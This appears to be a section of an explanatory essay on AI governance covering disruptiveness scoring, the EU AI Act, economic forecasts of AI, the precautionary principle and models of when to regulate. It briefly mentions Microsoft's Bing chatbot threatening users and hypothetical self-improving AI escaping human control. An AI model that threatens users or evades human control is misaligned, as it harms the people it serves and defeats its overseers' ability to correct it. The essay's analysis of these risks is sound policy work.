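The missing weights matter a lot in practice. Suppose a government can study either AI companions or automated AI research this year, but not both. AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends or partners. In automated AI research, AI systems design and test better AI systems. The table scores the potential of each use from 1 to 5. The scores are illustrative guesses, and a reader could reasonably change several of them.

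| Criterion | AI companions | Automated AI research | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 5 | 3 | Companions unsettle ideas of friendship and love; automated research mainly unsettles ideas of expertise |
| Range | 2 | 5 | Companions mostly affect private life; better AI could affect every field that uses it |
| Valence | 5 | 3 | People feel strongly about who befriends their children; research is remote from daily life |
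| Ethical salience | 4 | 4 | Companions could manipulate lonely people; automated research could weaken human control |
| Uncertainty | 3 | 5 | Researchers can study companions' users now; nobody knows how far AI can speed up its own improvement |
| Pace | 3 | 5 | Social habits change over years; each improved AI system could help build the next one faster |
| Irreversibility | 2 | 4 | A regulator could close a service; nobody could recall a discovery or a copied model |
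| Total | 24 | 29 | |

With equal weights, automated research scores higher than companions, 29 to 24. But Hopster's remarks suggest giving depth extra weight and perhaps leaving out reversibility. Without reversibility, automated research still leads by 28 to 27 if depth counts double, but companions lead by 32 to 31 if it counts triple. The ranking flips when depth has 2.5 times the weight of the other criteria, and the theory gives no basis for choosing a weight above or below that. An official who cares mostly about national security might instead keep all seven criteria and triple the weights of pace and reversibility, which would put automated research well ahead, 47 to 34.

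Overlap between criteria also affects the result. Fast changes are harder to predict, so automated research scores high on pace and uncertainty partly for the same reason. Averaging the two criteria into one reduces its lead under equal weights from five points to three.

The individual scores are therefore more useful than the total. High irreversibility is a good reason to act early, because people could not correct a mistake later. High depth is more a reason for public debate, for example about whether a chatbot should be allowed to tell a child that it loves them. The scores also don't measure whether a change is good or bad. An AI companion might comfort someone who has nobody else, and automated research might produce safer AI, so the official still has to work out what could go wrong and whether a rule would help.

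### Disruptiveness and the EU AI Act

*A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance* (Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these criteria alongside the European Union's AI Act. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and sorts uses of AI into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. It bans unacceptable uses, which include most emotion recognition at work, and imposes strict duties on high-risk ones.

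Marchiori and colleagues argue that risk assessment tends to concentrate on hard impacts, which are clear harms that people can measure and trace directly to a technology, such as pollution or injury. Soft impacts are changes in values, norms, habits and concepts. They are hard to measure, have tangled causes, and may not be clearly good or bad. A phone battery catching fire is a hard impact. Smartphones also changed expectations about when people should be available online, a soft impact that a safety inspection would have had no obvious way to record.

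One proposal for covering soft impacts is to rate AI systems from minimally to maximally disruptive. It keeps Hopster's seven criteria and adds an eighth, differential impact, which is how differently a technology affects different groups. A system can be severely disruptive because of one severe effect or several milder ones. The same technology may also cause less disruption in a society that has prepared for it with suitable institutions.

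Their examples are weak evidence that the method works. They describe the scores as speculative, and their ratings for social scoring, in which an AI system grades people on their behaviour, add up to nine although there are only eight dimensions. They also say that AI for assessing university students deserves attention but faces no compulsory rules under the Act, but the Act as adopted in 2024 lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes, at all levels of education, among its high-risk uses.

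Marchiori and colleagues recommend public debate, ethical oversight and new institutions, and would use the scores to decide which applications need discussion first. They do not want officials to ban everything disruptive, and they think many soft impacts are too uncertain to regulate. The distinction between hard and soft impacts supports this approach, because a form that lists only measurable harms will miss changes that people care about.

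Legal restrictions would be much harder to justify by how much a technology changes norms and values. A faulty AI controller in a lift could kill people without changing anybody's values, so it would be dangerous but hardly disruptive. The contraceptive pill changed many norms, and an official with the power to restrict technologies for their soft impacts could have used that power to defend the old ones. Some soft impacts turn into harms that a regulator can identify, such as discrimination in hiring, and Marchiori and colleagues accept that regulation may be feasible in those cases.

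### Economic growth and the share of work automated

Economists can measure the size of a technological change with numbers that governments already collect. The most common measure is growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. Others are productivity and the share of work that machines perform.

*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient by the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, uses past economic growth to argue against high expectations for AI. Steam engines, electricity, computers and the internet all changed the world, but trend growth in GDP per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. The record covers only the leading economy because poorer countries can grow faster by copying existing technology. Ramani and Wang conclude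 that expecting AI to do something hugely different requires strong evidence.

Their main explanation is bottlenecks. For example, an economy might have 50 people who write essays and 50 who construct buildings, with customers who always want one essay with each building. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, one writer can do more than the old 50 did, and the other 49 can move to construction. With 99 builders, output roughly doubles, even though writing has become 100 times more productive. Similarly, if AI reads all the research papers but people still have to run the experiments, the experiments limit the speed of discovery.

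The 3% record is a good starting point, but growth need not stay at that rate. It was close to zero for most of history before it sped up. Theory doesn't settle whether growth will accelerate again. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews growth models in which hard-to-improve tasks hold growth back even when AI produces ideas, and another in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

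The growth record is also limited evidence about governance. Electricity changed most of daily life and nuclear weapons transformed international politics, but neither pushed growth above 3%. Ordinary growth therefore doesn't imply ordinary social change. Ramani and Wang argue that AI would have to overcome the same obstacles to become an uncontrollable threat as to transform the economy. That may be true of an AI system that takes over by itself, but a model could help somebody build a weapon long before AI can build houses or run hospitals.

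The measured economic effects of AI are small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% if the related rise in share prices is included. Those figures measure extra spending rather than productivity, and Furman finds the signs of higher productivity debatable and not large. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small and that the recent improvement in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread, although they think large effects are likely later.

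How large a change appears also depends on which statistic people choose. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two for the year to early 2026. Output per hour worked grew by roughly 2.5%. Total factor productivity, which measures output beyond what extra labor and equipment explain, grew by only 0.07% after adjusting for how hard firms were working their existing staff and machines. Opposing politicians could cite the first figure as proof of an AI boom or the second as proof that there is none.

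Forecasts vary even more. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers that used the same formula, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Roughly, the formula multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. For example, if AI affects 5% of work and saves 15% of its cost, productivity rises by 0.75% in total. If it affects 25% and saves 30%, productivity rises by 7.5%. Acemoglu's inputs gave about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, while Aghion and Bunel's gave 0.5 to 1.3.

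*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) deals with this uncertainty by running one model of the US economy on three sets of assumptions, without estimating how likely each is. In *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic, the AI company whose institute published the paper, compares the results with earlier technologies. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the share of work involved.

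| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that use AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Unemployment | Little change | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
| Historical comparison | The internet | Bigger than the internet or the railroad | None |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15% a year by 2030, and workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some ways AI could speed up its own development, so Korinek and colleagues think they probably underestimate the effect of automated research.

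The scales differ so much that a change the size of the internet could be "transformative" on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale and "modest" on Anthropic's. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list the internet among the general purpose technologies, which are their historical comparison for "transformative," the middle level of their scale.

Other forecasters expect growth to be faster than usual but far slower than in the extreme scenario. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was annual US growth of 2.5% in 2030. Economists forecast growth of only 3.5% by 2050 even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. That figure is for total GDP, so growth per person would probably be a bit lower,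 around the old 3% record.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider annual economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They accept that AI's capabilities are exploding, but think double-digit growth would also require, among other things, fast automation across the whole economy and customers who keep spending on what AI can make. They recommend imagining how much richer people will be before choosing a growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year would double incomes in 15 years, which is already a huge change. Growth of 16.6% would multiply incomes by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30.

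One explanation for the disagreement, given in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), is that AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, but most economists do not. Karger and colleagues found instead that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. Their evidence is better because everyone in the survey forecast the effects of the same described capabilities. Their finding also means that crossing a capability threshold might not end the argument about economic impact.

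The share of work automated is closer to what workers experience, but it can be a poor guide to economic growth. Ramani and Wang give the example of fast-food ordering kiosks, which replace staff but don't do the job much better. A country could automate many jobs this way and become only slightly richer.

These measures can support policies on jobs and income. If the workers' share of income looks likely to fall by a quarter, as in the extreme scenario, there is a good case for planning new kinds of insurance or income support. The measures are much less useful for judging danger, because the models usually leave it out. Korinek and colleagues exclude catastrophic risks. The research organisation RAND uses a model to estimate that using AI agents, rather than limiting AI to tools, would add 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth between 2025 and 2045, but it assumes that people have solved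 the safety problems.

### Cut-offs and contested terms

None of these scales has an agreed cut-off. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not say how many aspects of life count as "most", and Hopster gives no score above which a technology is socially disruptive. The 3% figure is a historical record, and Ramani and Wang do not propose it as a threshold for government action. The scales can therefore support the case for governing AI, but none is ready to serve as a trigger for doing so.

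People disagree about what AGI is, which makes it hard to use as a milestone. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examines the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check this claim against competing kinds of definition. The evidence supported the claim under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on levels of capability, a human-style profile of mental abilities, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under an economic definition, the claim could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing labor.

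Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so some of those verdicts may have changed. Better AI will not settle how AGI should be defined, though. Whoever controls the definition also gains some power, because declaring that AGI has arrived could move share prices or bring a regulation into force. A company that would then be regulated has a reason to prefer a demanding definition.

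The same problem affects other terms for advanced AI. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review by the legal research institute LawAI, collects 101 definitions of 69 such terms. It warns that courts in many countries read undefined words in their ordinary sense, so a judge might not give "transformative AI" the meaning specialists intended. A law could instead refer to a statistic, such as workers' share of income, but such a statistic, like other signs of impact, would change too late to guide governance before harm occurs.

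## Precaution and the case against acting on possible futures

A government that acts before the statistics change acts without proof of harm. The best-known rule for this is the precautionary principle, which emerged in environmental law in the 1980s. Under this principle, governments should, roughly, guard against a serious danger even if scientists are not yet sure the danger is real. Critics argue that the principle would block useful technologies, and some philosophers think it is a mistake to base decisions on futures that may never happen.

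### Weak and strong precaution

The most influential wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is a weak form of precaution because it rules out only one reason for delay. A government may still decline to act because the measure costs too much or the threat is minor.

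Small island states argued for precaution in the climate negotiations of the 1990s, when the science was less settled than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador said in 1991 that these states could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us" (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology. The UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982) comes close to this, stating that activities "should not proceed" where their potential harms are not fully understood. In a 1995 dissent, Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice defended shifting the burden on the grounds that the party creating a danger often holds most of the information about it.

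Suppose biologists disagree about whether a new AI model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, officials may require safeguards without waiting for the biologists to agree. Under the strong form, the developer must withhold the model until it can show that the model would not help.

### Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong precaution, that restraint also carries risks. Strict approval rules keep dangerous drugs off the market, but some patients die waiting for good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. If the precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving a drug and delaying it. Sunstein concludes that the principle is paralysing, because it rules out "regulation,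 inaction, and every step in between". He argues that it seems to provide guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

The model that finds software flaws poses the same problem. Nobody can prove it safe to release, because it could help criminals attack a hospital, or safe to withhold, because the hospital's flaws could then go unrepaired.

A legislature can avoid the contradiction by placing the burden of proof only on new products. Drug regulators work roughly this way, and they do approve drugs. But the legislature then needs a reason to favour the status quo, in which people may already be dying of something the new product could prevent.

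John McGinnis, another American legal scholar, makes a related argument about AI. He thinks regulation aimed at a threat to human existence should wait until officials know more, because AI's benefits are substantial and certain while experts disagree about whether it poses that threat at all. The argument holds only if officials will learn enough before the danger arrives, which is the point in dispute.

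Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle, and his objection has little force against it. The Rio Declaration's wording limits governments to cost-effective measures. It doesn't forbid both options when each carries a serious risk, though it gives no method for choosing between them.

### Limiting precaution to catastrophes

A more demanding version of precaution can survive the objection if it applies only to some threats. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out such a version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurd as a general rule, since anyone who followed it would never cross a road. Gardiner takes from the philosopher John Rawls three conditions that make it reasonable: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond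 what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in ways they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined threats.

Suppose a developer can release a powerful model now or test it for six more months. If the worst realistic result of release is an epidemic that kills millions, and the worst result of testing is six months without a useful product, Gardiner's conditions probably favor testing. A permanent ban is much harder to justify. One condition is that people care little about the gains they give up, and they care a great deal about the cures that AI might help find over the next fifty years. Gardiner's version therefore supports delays and safeguards better than prohibitions. Its conditions don't clearly favor either choice if delay could also be catastrophic, for instance if the model is needed to stop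 an epidemic that has already begun.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of a disaster from AGI is not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. They use this as an argument against precaution, but a lack of reliable probabilities is one of the conditions for applying Gardiner's principle. The real disagreement is about whether the threat is realistic, so a sceptic would do better to challenge the mechanism by which AI is supposed to cause the disaster.

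Sunstein also makes an exception for cases where the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities. He thinks "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" in those cases, and that regulators should look for the cheapest way to get it. Druzin and colleagues point out that critics of AI regulation who rely on *Laws of Fear* tend to miss this exception. Their criticism is fair, but the exception supports regulating AI only if AI's worst outcomes are credible.

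### Does international law already require precaution?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, because AI might cause human extinction. They claim that nobody knows how likely this is, but that the risk is not zero. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that covers any grave threat to humanity as well as environmental threats, and it requires states to act rather than merely allowing them to. They also base the duty on the human right to life, which would let campaigners take complaints to existing human rights courts and committees.

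The claim about risk is too weak, since almost nothing has a risk of exactly zero. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea used a higher standard in 2011, when it required states to respond to "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues can offer some indications, including a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. Expert opinion is relevant, but it is weaker evidence than a demonstrated mechanism.

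The legal status of the principle is also uncertain. The 2011 tribunal saw only a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised the principle as part of customary law. At least one legal scholar whom Druzin and colleagues cite thinks general international law confines the principle to environmental matters.

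The International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change partly supports their argument. The court agreed that a state fails to exercise due diligence, the level of care the law expects, if it disregards plausible indications of risk. It added that states should not delay prevention because the science is uncertain. Precaution can therefore require action. But the court was interpreting a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and it held that precaution guides states "where applicable". A lawyer who wants to apply the opinion to AI has to find another duty to which precaution applies. The court also had authoritative scientific reports showing that greenhouse gases were already causing significant harm.

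Druzin and colleagues look for that duty in the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, including threats from private companies, even if they are not imminent. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the committee considered islanders' claims about rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. An AI developer's government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from a danger it expects in ten years.

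The European cases also give limited support. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must protect people from dangerous activities such as running a rubbish tip near homes. But in the leading case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, methane at the tip had already exploded and killed 39 people. Experts had warned officials about the gas beforehand, so the mechanism and location of the danger were known. An AI system that escapes human control would be a very different sort of threat, and a court would have to extend the cases a long way to cover it.

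Druzin and colleagues' most far-reaching suggestion is that developers should have to prove their products safe before selling them. They concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks enough international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to interpret a treaty as reversing the burden in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

Two more modest conclusions are easier to defend. The court's 2025 opinion requires states to seek out the scientific information they need to judge a danger, and expecting the same of states that host the leading AI developers would be a fairly small step. Precaution can also protect states that choose to act. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists. A state that restricted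 a dangerous AI product could use that reasoning against a trade complaint. Neither conclusion settles what the rules should be, and Druzin and colleagues leave that open, so a state might claim to have met its duty by funding a testing institute.

### Nordmann's "If and Then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to how people talk about the future, an issue that comes before any of these rules. *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007) responded to ethicists who debated what nanotechnology might do to human bodies and minds. They often began a sentence with a mere possibility ("if this technology ever works") and ended it with a consequence that needed attention now. Nordmann complains that by then they were treating the possibility almost as a fact.

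One of Nordmann's examples concerns ageing. We can reasonably say that if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. But accusing someone of complicity in murder today for doubting that the treatment will ever exist is unreasonable, because the accusation ignores the condition that people can stop ageing.

Arguments about AI can also treat a possible future as certain. One such argument is that if AI systems learn to improve themselves, they may quickly escape human control, so governments must limit AI training this year. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI learns to improve itself without much human help, a 50% chance that this then happens too fast for people to respond, and a 50% chance that the resulting system escapes control. The chance of the whole sequence is 12.5%, so treating it as certain overstates its probability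 eightfold.

Even a 12.5% chance of losing control of AI would be alarming. People buy fire insurance though a fire is unlikely, and a government can likewise prepare for an unlikely disaster. Nordmann's point is a good reason to remember that the scenario is conditional and to estimate the probability of each step, but it doesn't show that a government should ignore the possibility.

Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce, so concern devoted to imaginary problems leaves less for real ones. Critics of AI safety research often argue similarly that it draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replies in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that a rule against speculative scenarios would exclude some of the most important ethical questions and leave scientists without guidance while they decide what to build. The scarcity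 argument is stronger for money and civil servants' time than for public debate, since a ministry with ten AI specialists has to choose what they work on.

### When anticipation avoids determinism

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends anticipatory ethics, the attempt to identify a technology's moral problems early enough to change its design. He accepts that much of this work has been poor, and blames technological determinism, here meaning the belief that one can predict a technology's overall effects from its internal properties alone. For example, some writers predicted that recommendation algorithms would inevitably trap people in political echo chambers. The actual effects were much more complicated, because they also depended on what people did.

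Lazar's remedy is to stay within a "technological horizon". This means considering plausible extensions of existing AI systems and asking what would happen if people used them in roughly today's institutions. Within that range, an ethicist should look for particular features that make good or bad outcomes more likely, and then for places where someone could intervene, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out.

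For instance, AI agents that carry out long tasks for their users could strengthen the technology platforms that supply them, because those platforms already have a lot of power over their users. Whether this happens depends on who owns the platforms as well as on what the agents can do. People could also prevent it, perhaps by building agents that answer only to their users, whereas a determinist would treat the concentration of power as inevitable.

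Lazar thinks anticipation is most needed when a technology is advancing quickly and could spread soon after its discovery, when its possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and when people have some way to influence those outcomes. AI fits these conditions fairly well. Developers can send a new model to millions of users in a software update, and they can change its behavior directly. But Narayanan and Kapoor think new technologies usually take a long time to spread through an economy, which would leave more time to wait and see.

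Lazar cites research on discrimination by machine learning systems as a success for early warning. Researchers showed that careless use of these systems would produce biased decisions, and the resulting harm has been smaller than their work might have led people to fear. Lazar credits the warnings. This is plausible, but the harm could also have been smaller because the warnings overstated the danger. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with places that ignored the warnings.

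Transformative AI is the hardest case for Lazar's account. Lazar uses the term for AI with unprecedented abilities that rapidly changes nearly every part of society, and thinks it is probably within the horizon. It would probably come from today's leading companies, resemble today's systems and arrive in a society much like the present one. But the method relies on holding institutions roughly fixed, and transformative AI would by definition soon change them. The account is therefore more convincing about the technology's first effects than about the society that follows.

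### How much evidence does policy need?

Even a careful forecast may fall short of the evidence some people want before governments act. Much of this argument concerns SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very large AI models to take reasonable care against disasters such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, had opposed the bill because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused such harm. The investor Martin Casado wanted regulators to establish AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing computer systems, before they made special rules.

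Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made a more careful version of this argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), asking for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal". On this view, a ban would need much better evidence than a reporting requirement would.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high bar for evidence favors delay, because the available evidence is skewed. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can quickly spot a model that insults an ethnic group, but may miss subtler bias in the words it associates with that group. And there is no record of an unprecedented disaster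 before it happens, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986.

The Microsoft case supports the argument better than the Challenger case does. The shuttle's engineers had received safety warnings, so the people in charge had evidence and discounted it. Microsoft kept the relevant evidence about Bing to itself, and only a legal duty would have made the company publish it.

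Casper and colleagues also compare the calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a useful warning about motives, since Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen authors on Bommasani's article had ties to AI or technology companies that it did not disclose. But tobacco companies were denying strong evidence that smoking was already killing people, while the evidence for AI's most extreme risks is thin, and someone can honestly say so.

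Casper and colleagues' best argument relies on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing evidence. If officials never require incident reports, they may still lack data in ten years.

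The distinction is helpful, although process rules can be burdensome too. Registering a model might take an afternoon, but an outside risk assessment could take months. If the developer has to wait for the assessment before releasing the model, the rule works as a temporary ban. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to do many of these things. That shows large companies can manage the requirements, but a small one might struggle.

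The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since both want better evidence for stronger measures. In 2025 Bommasani's group and three more authors argued in *Science* that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how much evidence should be enough to stop or delay a release.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio and a team of over 30 experts wrote for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI's abilities grow quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but the report usefully adds that officials who act too early may entrench rules that don't work. It makes no policy recommendations. In July 2026, a separate UN scientific panel also warned governments that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance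 to use it has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### Which objections a threshold can answer

A well-specified threshold answers some of these objections. Suppose researchers ask people with no training in biology to attempt a harmless laboratory task that requires the same skills as making a dangerous virus. With only a search engine, 10% succeed. A rule requires the developer of a new model to add strong safeguards before releasing it if at least 20% succeed with the model's help.

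This rule keeps Nordmann's "if" because it requires safeguards only if AI reaches 20%, and nobody has to believe that it ever will. The rule also measures marginal risk, as Casado wanted, by comparing the model with a search engine. And it makes it harder to use doubt to delay safeguards, since a company that agreed to the 20% figure in advance cannot easily demand a higher one after its model reaches 25%.

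Such a rule only partly answers Sunstein's objection. The safeguards affect only one dangerous ability, so they block fewer legitimate uses than a general ban would. But they might also keep a vaccine researcher from getting help, and the test result can't show whether that loss is smaller than the danger. Someone still has to compare the two when writing the rule, and preferably again after seeing how it works.

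Thresholds can also reintroduce determinism, because a test score is a property of the technology, and a rule based only on the score would ignore whether laboratories screen their orders or who can get access to the model. Lazar's approach would require checking those things too. Thresholds also don't solve the problem of scarce attention, because officials still have to decide which possible dangers deserve a test. Harms that develop slowly across a whole society may never produce a score.

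Finally, tests can be inconclusive. If 40 people try the task with the model and six succeed, the success rate is 15%, but with so few people the true rate could easily be above 20%. The threshold alone doesn't settle what the developer should do. Several developers faced a similar problem in 2025, when they could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they released the models with extra safeguards. They treated the lack of proof of safety as a reason for caution, which is closer to strong precaution than to weak. A legislator who wanted the weaker version would require safeguards only once a test had clearly shown the danger.

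## Economic models of whether to act early or wait

Economists have built models to compare the costs of acting early and of waiting for better evidence. The models support conflicting policies on AI, and a small example shows why.

### An example with three periods

Suppose a new technology has a 5% chance of being harmful. If it is, each period of use without controls brings a 20% chance of a loss of 1,000. Controls prevent the loss but cost 4 a period. One period of uncontrolled use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and there are three periods in all.

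If the government waits, the expected loss in the first period is 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 10. The government then knows whether the technology is harmful. In the 5% of cases where it is, the government pays for controls in the other two periods, which adds 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. Waiting therefore costs 10.4 on average.

If the government acts early, it pays 4 for controls in the first period. If researchers can find out in a laboratory during that period whether the technology is harmful, the government then keeps the controls only if it is, which again adds 0.4, for a total of 4.4. But if only uncontrolled use can reveal the harm, the controls also stop anyone from learning about it. The government then has to keep them for all three periods, at a cost of 12, because lifting them after one period would only postpone the risk and cost 14.2.

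Early control therefore costs 6 less than waiting in the first case and 1.6 more in the second, although the danger and the price of controls are the same in both. The second result would reverse if the chance of harm were 6% instead of 5%, because waiting would then cost about 12.5, which is more than early control.

The ability to change course also has a value, which economists call option value. In the laboratory case, committing to three periods of controls would cost the government 12, so being able to drop them after one period saves 7.6. Option value matters most when one of the choices is irreversible. If a developer publishes the files that people need to run its model, for example, the government can't impose controls later. Waiting then means an expected loss of 10 in every period, or 30 in total, so early control is better even if it costs 12.

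### When time alone reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a technology's dangers over time, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many people use it. Their model economy has many sectors, and each uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which would be a disaster. If a disaster strikes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage and returns to the old one if it can.

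Some sectors will be unable to stop using AI once they have adopted it. Schools, for example, might have to keep chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less. The model also makes damage proportional to the technology's quality, on the assumption that more capable AI does more harm when people misuse it.

Every year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%. Out of 100 possible worlds, 20 have a disaster coming and 80 are safe. After 20 years, the disaster will have struck in about 13 of the 20, leaving about 7 where it is still coming. People who have seen no disaster by then should put the chance that one is coming at about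 8%, or 7 of the remaining 87 worlds.

A sector should adopt the technology when the immediate gain is larger than the expected loss from being stuck with it in a disaster. This produces a damage threshold, L. Sectors whose damage would be below L should adopt the technology, and the others should wait:

L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − r) / (μλη) − r / (ρ − g_O)]

In this formula, α is how well the new technology suits the sectors, r is the old technology's quality divided by the new one's, and η is the chance of being stuck. The discount rate ρ is how much less people value output for each year they have to wait for it, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. The threshold L separates safer uses from more dangerous ones, rather than marking a level of AI capability. It rises as people become less worried about a disaster or as the new technology improves relative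 to the old one, so more sectors adopt the new technology.

In the example, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. If a disaster occurred, half the sectors using the new technology would be stuck, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The table applies the formula to two possible growth rates for the new technology.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors that should have adopted, at 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have adopted, at 3.8% growth |
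|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe. The delay comes partly from the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so people lose little by waiting at first.

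Surprisingly, the technology with faster growth should take longer to spread through the whole economy. One reason is that its potential damage also grows faster. At a 4% discount rate, the present value of damage that continues forever is about 71 times its first year's amount if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. The other reason is that when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

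The 60-year figure shouldn't be taken too literally, because it depends on a growth rate only 0.2 percentage points below the discount rate. As that gap closes, the optimal level of adoption in the model falls almost to zero. The direction of the result also depends on the type and size of the damage. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster growth makes faster adoption optimal if the damage is a fixed amount or is smaller than what the technology produces.

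One argument is that many of the feared dangers of AI grow with its capabilities. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since a better model can break into more systems. It is less plausible for students who get AI to write their essays, because a model only needs to be good enough to fool a teacher. A government could therefore have reason to slow down one use of AI as it improves but not another.

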